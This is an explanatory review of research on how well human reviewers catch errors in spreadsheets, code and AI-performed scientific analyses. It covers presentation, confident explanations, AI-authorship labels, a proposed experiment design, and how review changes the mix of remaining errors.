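Clearer presentation doesn't always help people find errors. In the layout experiment by Galletta and colleagues, 113 MBA students searched a one-page spreadsheet for eight planted errors. Four groups worked either on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its value.

Overall, the students found about half the errors. Those with paper found more than those with only a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than students who saw only the numbers. The special printout didn't increase the number of errors found, although it seemed to reduce false alarms.

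This counts against the idea that making the logic visible is enough to expose its faults. But it doesn't show that a clear layout hides errors, because none of the layouts was deliberately messy. Each layout also had only about 23 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Complex code seems to make people accept more errors. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a code revision. Some participants saw a correct revision and others saw an incorrect one. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This supports the view that clean code exposes errors, if "clean" means simple. But complex code can also be well formatted, and the experiment doesn't show what effect formatting has.

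Reviewers like readable code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), participants looked at four security flaws in real Java projects and chose between two fixes for each. The analysis covered 79 Master's students and 14 professionals, of whom 86% said readability had influenced their choices and 82% said comments had.

Participants who noticed a conflict between readability and security tended to choose security. One found the second fix easier to understand but chose the first because the second didn't check file names properly. However, the researchers had already checked that every fix worked, so the experiment can't show whether readability would have hidden a real fault.

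### Whether AI code is actually cleaner

The evidence on whether AI writes cleaner code than people is mixed. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared developers' code with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and the human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. But the AI code had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security flaws.

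CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* is less favourable to AI code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, analysed 470 sets of changes to open-source software, 320 of them partly written by AI. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI-assisted changes, formatting problems were nearly three times as common, and logic and correctness problems were about 75% more common.

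CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in such results. It also couldn't confirm who had written each change, so it relied on signs of AI use. Developers who leave such signs may differ from those who use AI without leaving any.

Both studies can be right, because code can be simple and still have bad names. But they make it hard to argue that AI code in general is unusually clean and that this makes its errors harder to see. Both date from 2025, and newer models may write tidier code. Neither was specifically about scientific analyses. Scientists who write scripts for their own use are probably less tidy than professional developers, so an AI's script could look clean by comparison.

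Reviewers don't seem to approve AI code without scrutiny once they start discussing it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra discussion could mean that the AI code was worse, harder to follow or less trusted. The figure is also weak evidence about code that nobody discusses. In a review of earlier research, Rahman, Alam and colleagues note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) that many changes made by AI agents get no human review.

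### Confident explanations

An explanation can mislead a reviewer even if the code is ugly. The best evidence is the experiment by Ore and colleagues, in which correct suggestions helped programmers name a variable's unit and wrong ones misled them.

Suppose an AI's comments about units are right 95% of the time and affect people as much as those suggestions did. Reviewers who see the comments would name the right unit about 71% of the time, compared with 51% for those who see none. Comments would help on average even if they were right only slightly more than half the time, so it is sensible for a scientist to learn from experience to rely on them. But for the 5% of variables with a wrong comment, where the reviewer is most needed, accuracy would fall from 51% without comments to 28% with them.

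Spinellis connects this to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less. Research in several critical fields suggests that people given automated advice are more likely to accept wrong recommendations and less likely to notice problems the system didn't mention. This may also be why the business users who read only an AI's account of its work seldom noticed what it had left out.

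It is much less clear that confidence causes the harm. The suggestions in the unit experiment misled people even though they came with a note that they might be wrong. Analysts who noticed errors faster because the AI had stated an assumption may have been helped by the information rather than the more tentative tone.

A fair test of tone would keep the information the same. For example, some reviewers could read "The values are in mg/dL" and others "The values are probably in mg/dL". None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

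### Results that people want to see

The best evidence that any of the four things makes reviewers catch fewer errors is the trial of positive-outcome bias mentioned earlier (Emerson et al., 2010, summarised by EASE). Two orthopaedics journals sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a manuscript about a clinical trial. The versions differed only in whether they reported a positive main finding or no difference between the treatments.

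Reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version, were more likely to recommend it for publication, and gave its methods higher scores even though the methods sections were identical.

Some reviewers may have noticed the same errors in both versions but listed them only when they wanted to reject the paper. That can't easily explain the methods scores, which suggest that the result changed their opinion of the work itself.

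People make similar misjudgements outside science. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment on medical decisions, describes research on *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out. In one study, basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn very little from it. A scientist who looks for bugs only after a disappointing result shows much the same bias.

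This probably also matters for AI-performed analyses, although Emerson and colleagues' manuscript was about a clinical trial, because some errors produce the very results that discourage checking. Selecting proteins before splitting the data raises R², so the analysis looks successful. Shifting the labels in the fever trial can make a working drug look useless, which may lead the scientist to check the code. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss leakage than an equally visible error that makes the results worse. Emerson and colleagues' study doesn't test this directly, because both versions of the manuscript contained the same errors.

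### Knowing that an AI wrote the code

Most of the evidence shows that reviewers trust code less, or no differently, when they know an AI wrote it, so labeling code as AI-written is unlikely to hide errors by making reviewers trust it more. In the survey of 239 software practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. When they still had doubts about a change, 43.9% would block it if an AI wrote it, compared with 19.4% if a human did.

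People don't always review code the way they say they do. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before October 2021, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked longer at the labelled passages, by about 5 seconds on one six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and by about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage.

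Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues take shorter eye jumps as a sign of closer reading, but the participants' jumps were about the same length as before. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of these faults the participants found. They cite another study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. That could mean looking longer helps, or that people stare at a bug once they have noticed it.

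The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Seven of them checked whether the code matched the prompt. A label like this identifies the code's author and also shows what the code should do, so it could help reviewers find errors without changing how much they trust AI.

Labels may also affect people in opposite ways. Participants who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for style problems, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. If a label makes some people better at finding a wrong calculation and others worse, the average detection rate could stay the same.

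*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. A sentence above the code said whether the author had used AI. This disclosure had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left.

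The same engineers gave lower ratings when the code supposedly came from a junior colleague instead of a senior one, with a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations in the author's perceived competence. The 95% interval for the AI label's effect ran from −0.13 to +0.06, which rules out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found at a Chinese technology company. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, so they may have had little reason to think less of someone who did. Some may also have overlooked the AI label.

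Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs people found. The number of comments is a poor substitute, because a comment may be about a variable name rather than a bug. When comments were optional, some engineers left none, even on code with planted bugs.

In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, an AI label made some participants less willing to choose a fix. Participants first chose between two fixes, both written by AI models. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again.

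| Who supposedly wrote the chosen fix | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| An AI | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

The professionals' identical rates are weak reassurance because they come from only 14 people, who made four choices each. All the fixes worked, so whether someone switched or stayed doesn't show whether they can catch errors. The students' choices show only that a label can affect a decision between two acceptable options.

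Two other experiments tested labels on code that could be wrong. Singh and colleagues found no reliable effect of a human or AI label on whether people accepted correct or incorrect revisions. Tang, Chen and colleagues had 28 people check and repair code written by GitHub Copilot, and told half of them that an AI had written it (*Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, 2024). According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues, those who were told did more of some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. The study was small and involved people fixing code, but it suggests that a label could help them find errors.

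Labels that suggest skill may be more dangerous. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) asked 72 Master's students to review security fixes from automated tools, some possibly wrong. Iannone and colleagues report that these reviewers were more willing to accept fixes from a tool described as a security specialist. Together with the effect of a senior job title at Microsoft, this suggests that the label "written by our best scientific model" could reassure reviewers in a way that "written by AI" does not.

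### An experiment that would test the claim

No published experiment seems to have given people the same errors in tidy and untidy code, varied the label separately, and counted how many errors they found. The closest ones each lack something:

| Experiment | What differed | What researchers measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Label, complexity | Acceptance of right and wrong revisions | Tidy and untidy versions of the same code |
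| Butler and colleagues | AI label, author's seniority | Ratings, number of comments | Which planted bugs people found |
| Khojah and colleagues | AI label | Eye movements | Which planted faults people found |
| Schankin and colleagues | Length of names | Time taken to find a defect | People who never found it |
| Galletta and colleagues | Spreadsheet layout | Errors found | Code and labels |

A suitable experiment could use 24 short analysis scripts with one error each. Half the errors would be conceptual and half mechanical. Researchers would write two versions of each script that perform the same calculations and print the same output. The tidy version would have descriptive names, comments and a consistent layout, while the untidy one would have short names and no comments.

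Code comments about a conceptual error should repeat the mistake, because a comment stating the correct plan would give it away. Comments about a slip should describe the correct plan, because a slip is an error in carrying out that plan. Tidy code may therefore help reviewers catch slips but not conceptual errors, so the researchers should report the two kinds separately.

Each reviewer would check four faulty scripts, two tidy and two untidy, without seeing the same script twice. The researchers would tell half the reviewers that an AI wrote all the scripts and the other half that a colleague did. Everyone would get the same brief, neutral description of each analysis, so that explanations and pleasing results didn't affect their reviews. Reviewers would have to say what was wrong, not just reject the script.

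Measuring false alarms requires correct scripts, which are hard to produce. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, AI reviewers rejected supposedly defect-free code 113 times, and most of their objections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests. The researchers built their own collection of planted defects because they knew of no established benchmark for AI-written scientific code. Some of those defects might be suitable here if the human reviewers knew enough astrophysics.

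The number of reviewers depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the errors in one condition and 35% in the other, a difference of 15 points. In the simplest design, where each person checks one faulty script, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 167

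That makes 334 people in total. One study can test both tidiness and the label with those same people, about 84 for each combination. Testing whether the label changes the effect of tidiness by 15 points would take about four times as many people, or roughly 1,300.

Having each reviewer check four scripts reduces the number of reviewers needed. If a reviewer's results on any two scripts have a correlation of 0.2, about 134 reviewers would be enough for the label and 67 for tidiness. But these numbers apply only to those 24 errors, and tidiness and labels will probably matter more for some errors than for others. If their effects vary from error to error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment needs about 200 reviewers to support conclusions about errors in general. With only eight errors, as in the spreadsheet experiments, it would need thousands, because the result would depend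 heavily on which eight the researchers chose.

The researchers would also have to test the errors on a small group first and keep those that about half the group finds. If only 5% of reviewers find an error in the untidy script, tidying the code can't lower detection by 15 points.

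## Which errors remain after review

The errors that remain after review depend on how often the AI makes each type of error and how often reviewers catch it. If the AI makes many more slips than mistakes of reasoning, most of the remaining errors can be slips even when reviewers catch a larger share of them.

### How review changes the mix

Let *f*ᵢ be the share of errors that belong to type *i* before review, and *d*ᵢ the detection rate for that type. If someone fixes every error that reviewers find, the share of type *i* among the surviving errors is:

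*f*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ) / Σ *f*ⱼ(1 − *d*ⱼ)

The denominator is the sum of the same product over all error types. The student spreadsheets in Aurigemma and Panko's study contained 81 conceptual errors and 16 mechanical ones. Reviewers found 48% of the conceptual errors and 69% of the mechanical ones, which left 42 conceptual and 5 mechanical errors. Conceptual errors therefore rose from 84% of all errors before review to 89% of those that remained.

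The next table applies the same two detection rates to other mixes of errors. These mixes are assumptions, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The last column swaps the rates, as if reviewers were better at catching conceptual errors.

| Conceptual and mechanical errors before review | Conceptual share after review | Conceptual share with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
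| 95% and 5% (assumed) | 97% | 92% |
| 84% and 16% (the spreadsheets) | 89% | 75% |
| 50% and 50% (assumed) | 62% | 38% |
| 30% and 70% (assumed) | 42% | 21% |

In the bottom row, most of the surviving errors are mechanical, even though reviewers catch mechanical errors at a higher rate than other errors. With these detection rates, mechanical errors are the majority after review whenever they make up more than about 62% of errors before review.

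The mix of errors affects the result more here than the detection rates do. Swapping the rates changes the result by 5 to 25 percentage points, while moving from the top row to the bottom row changes it by 55. The detection rates would matter more if the gap between them were bigger. If reviewers caught 90% of mechanical errors and 10% of conceptual ones, 79% of the remaining errors would be conceptual even in the bottom row.

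The formula also assumes that people fix what they find. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 13 professionals tried to correct a spreadsheet with planted errors. One of the errors was a formula that took its value from the wrong cell on another sheet. Of the professionals, 38% fixed it and another 46% noticed it but changed the formula incorrectly. About 85% detected the error, yet it remained after 62% of the reviews. To allow for this, we can multiply each detection rate by the share of detected errors that people fix correctly.

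A count of the errors that remain after review, like a detection rate, doesn't measure how much harm they do. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example in which an AI should simulate moving atoms in steps of 2 femtoseconds. Using steps of 1 femtosecond only wastes time, but using steps of 3 corrupts the physics without stopping the simulation.

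### What is known about the errors AI makes

No published study seems to report the shares of conceptual and mechanical errors in scientific analyses by current AI systems. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest source, with a review of 126 studies. It first appeared in December 2025 and now covers research up to June 2026. Functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, appeared in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, such as poor error handling, appeared in 59%, and syntax bugs in 48%.

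These percentages are shares of studies, not of bugs. A study that found one syntax error counts as much as one that found a thousand, so the percentages can't be used as *f* in the formula.

Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, counted individual errors in a 21,000-line Python program that Claude wrote, along with all its tests. The program recovers message formats from Apple software. In 15 of the 105 code-generation events that Leith could examine (14%), Claude introduced an error that the tests later caught:

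- Eight errors were in the tests themselves.
- Four were in the program.
- Three arose when Claude changed the program correctly but didn't update the tests to match.

Claude fixed all 15 before committing the code to the project, so a reviewer of the finished program would face only the errors that the tests had missed, which Leith's method couldn't count. The program also isn't a scientific analysis, and a script that a scientist uses once may have no tests.

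Leith also checked what Claude told the user during the work. Claude's statements were 94% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but 79% accurate when it proposed a design fix. This suggests it was more likely to be wrong about what to do than about details it could look up.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) provides the best evidence from science. Zhang and Branson gave coding agents the data, code and text of eight papers on brain activity in mice. The agents had to convert each dataset to a common format and use it to train a decoder, a model that predicts behaviour and features of the task from brain activity. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent each tried every dataset three times.

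All 48 runs produced a working decoder, but only 11 matched the researchers' own solution on every measure of the result. That standard was sometimes too strict. For example, it penalised an agent for recording a variable in seconds instead of minutes, which made no difference to the task.

Two people therefore also judged 1,236 individual decisions by the agents. The first reviewer flagged 159 of them (13%) as incorrect or concerning. Zhang and Branson report that the failures were "rarely simple execution errors". Most involved scientific interpretation or choices about processing, such as which trials and neurons to include or what an ambiguously named variable meant. In one run, Claude Code divided the recordings into time intervals so long that they hid much of the brain activity. Its decoder still scored better than the researchers' own, so a reviewer who looked only at the score would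 have had no reason to object.

This suggests a mix of errors closer to the top of the table than the bottom, although some of these processing choices could be mechanical errors. The agents also didn't have to choose a statistical model, so the task left out one important kind of conceptual error.

In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions about scientific data, most of it synthetic. Weaker models often chose the wrong variables. Stronger models did this less, and mainly failed by using the wrong method, applying a method incorrectly, or misjudging how variables were related. The errors also varied by field. In biology, models often used generic statistics where the problem needed a specialised analysis. Errors in choosing variables, including mismatched units, were most common in physics.

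Studies of more general data analysis disagree about where agents go wrong. Yan and colleagues found that silent errors most often involved the wrong scope or selection of data. According to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), agents usually select the right data but plan the calculation badly or carry it out incorrectly. The two studies used different tasks and error categories. In the second, GPT-5 classified most of the errors, and its labels fully matched a person's in only 20 of 30 cases.

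### Why older figures may no longer hold

Agents now routinely run their code and fix it when it crashes, so some kinds of error are gone before anyone reviews the work. *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* (Wang, Danek and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in models such as GPT-4o. When the models could read the logs from a failed attempt, they fixed many errors such as selecting columns that didn't exist. A larger share of the remaining failures were programs that ran but failed the researchers' tests.

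Figures that include crashes therefore cover a different set of errors from the one a reviewer faces. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, for example, about a quarter of the issues were build or compile failures, or similar errors that basic checks can find.

Gao and colleagues also report that low-level bugs became less common as OpenAI's GPT models improved, while logic errors became more prominent. This fits the newer studies of science, but the trend they describe only runs up to GPT-4o, and only one of the 126 studies covered Claude Code. They warn that researchers have studied some models far more than others, which affects how many types of bug the studies report for each model.

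The mix can change even when the model stays the same. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same 30 questions three times in each set-up, for a total of 90 runs:

| Silent error | Question only | With a description of the dataset | With the description and up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong table shape | 4 | 10 | 9 |
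| Wrong unit | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong values | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | 23 | 21 |

Wrong filters fell from 85% to 10% of the silent errors, mostly because the model received a list of the dataset's codes and their meanings. A scientist who supplies good documentation may therefore have to look for different errors from one who supplies none.

Unit errors appear to rise partly because the benchmark recorded only the first problem in each answer. It checked filters before units, so an answer with both problems counted as a filter error. Shi and colleagues also recorded only the first error, which may exaggerate the difference between the errors of stronger and weaker models.

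Automatic checks change the mix of remaining errors in the way the survival formula predicts. Yan and colleagues built an agent called RADAR that checks operations as it works. For example, it rejects an attempt to combine two top-five lists without a rule for pairing their rows, which would produce 25 rows instead of five. Errors in transforming data affected 3.7% of RADAR's delivered answers, compared with 12.4% of DS-STAR's, while errors of scope or selection affected 15.6%, compared with 17.6%. Errors of scope or selection therefore made up 56% of RADAR's silent errors, compared with 42% of DS-STAR's, even though RADAR made fewer of them. RADAR also searches files differently, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

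### What more reviewers add

If three reviewers each have a 63% chance of finding any given error, and their chances are independent, all three will miss it about 5% of the time (0.37³), so together they should find about 95% of the errors. In Panko's experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors, but groups of three found only 83%. There was one case out of 160 (20 groups, eight errors) in which a group left out an error that a member had found, so such omissions explain less than one percentage point of the 12-point gap.

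Bishop and McDaid found a similar gap among reviewers who worked alone. They gave 34 accounting students a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors, and the students corrected 58% of them on average. The researchers then pooled the corrections from every possible set of three students. The sets corrected 81% on average, but would have corrected 93% if the students had missed errors independently and all the errors had been equally difficult.

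This gap arises because some errors are hard for almost everyone. Poor discussion can't explain it, because there was no discussion. Differences in skill can't explain it either, because pooling every possible set doesn't group weak students together. On average, a set does as well as three students of average skill would.

Suppose an analysis contains ten errors. Each reviewer has an 82% chance of finding each of the seven easy ones and an 18% chance of finding each of the three hard ones. These numbers are invented to match Panko's results, and others would fit too. With *n* reviewers, (1 − *d*ᵢ) in the survival formula becomes (1 − *d*ᵢ)ⁿ.

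| Reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found with seven easy and three hard | Hard errors as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 66% |
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | Over 99% |

Adding two reviewers raises detection of the hard errors from 18% to 45%, a bigger gain than for the easy ones. This agrees with Panko's finding that groups helped most with the types of error individuals found hardest. But more than half of the hard errors remain, and finding 95% of all the errors would take about nine reviewers.

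The type of error explains only part of why some errors are harder to correct than others. Bishop and McDaid's students corrected 11% of the clerical errors, such as misspellings, but 63% to 65% of each other type. If all the errors within each type had been equally hard, sets of three students would together have corrected 89% of all errors. They actually corrected 81%, so difficulty also varied a good deal within the types.

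A reviewer with different knowledge can therefore add more than another reviewer similar to the rest. Suppose one of the three reviewers in the ten-error example is a specialist who finds 80% of the hard errors but only half of the easy ones. The team would then find 95% of the errors instead of 83%, even though the specialist alone would find slightly fewer than either of the others. Extra reviewers may not help find an error like the missing plate in the glucose script unless one of them knows how the laboratory ran the samples.

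Two human evaluators checked AI-run science for Zhang and Branson. The first flagged 159 decisions and the second flagged 154, including 95 of the same ones. Together they flagged 218, or 37% more than the first did alone. If every flag were a real error and the evaluators worked independently, the two-reviewer estimate would be 159 × 154 / 95, or about 258 errors, which leaves about 40 that neither noticed. Some flags were probably matters of opinion, which would make that estimate too high, while errors that are hard for everyone to notice would make it too low.

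Both evaluators could compare the agents' work with a solution the researchers had written by hand, which a scientist reviewing a new analysis wouldn't have. AI judges without that solution did worse. Of the 159 decisions the first evaluator had flagged, Claude flagged 45 and Codex flagged 89. Claude also flagged 87 decisions that the evaluator had accepted, and Codex flagged 234. Zhang and Branson found no evidence that having one company's model judge the work of another's helped.
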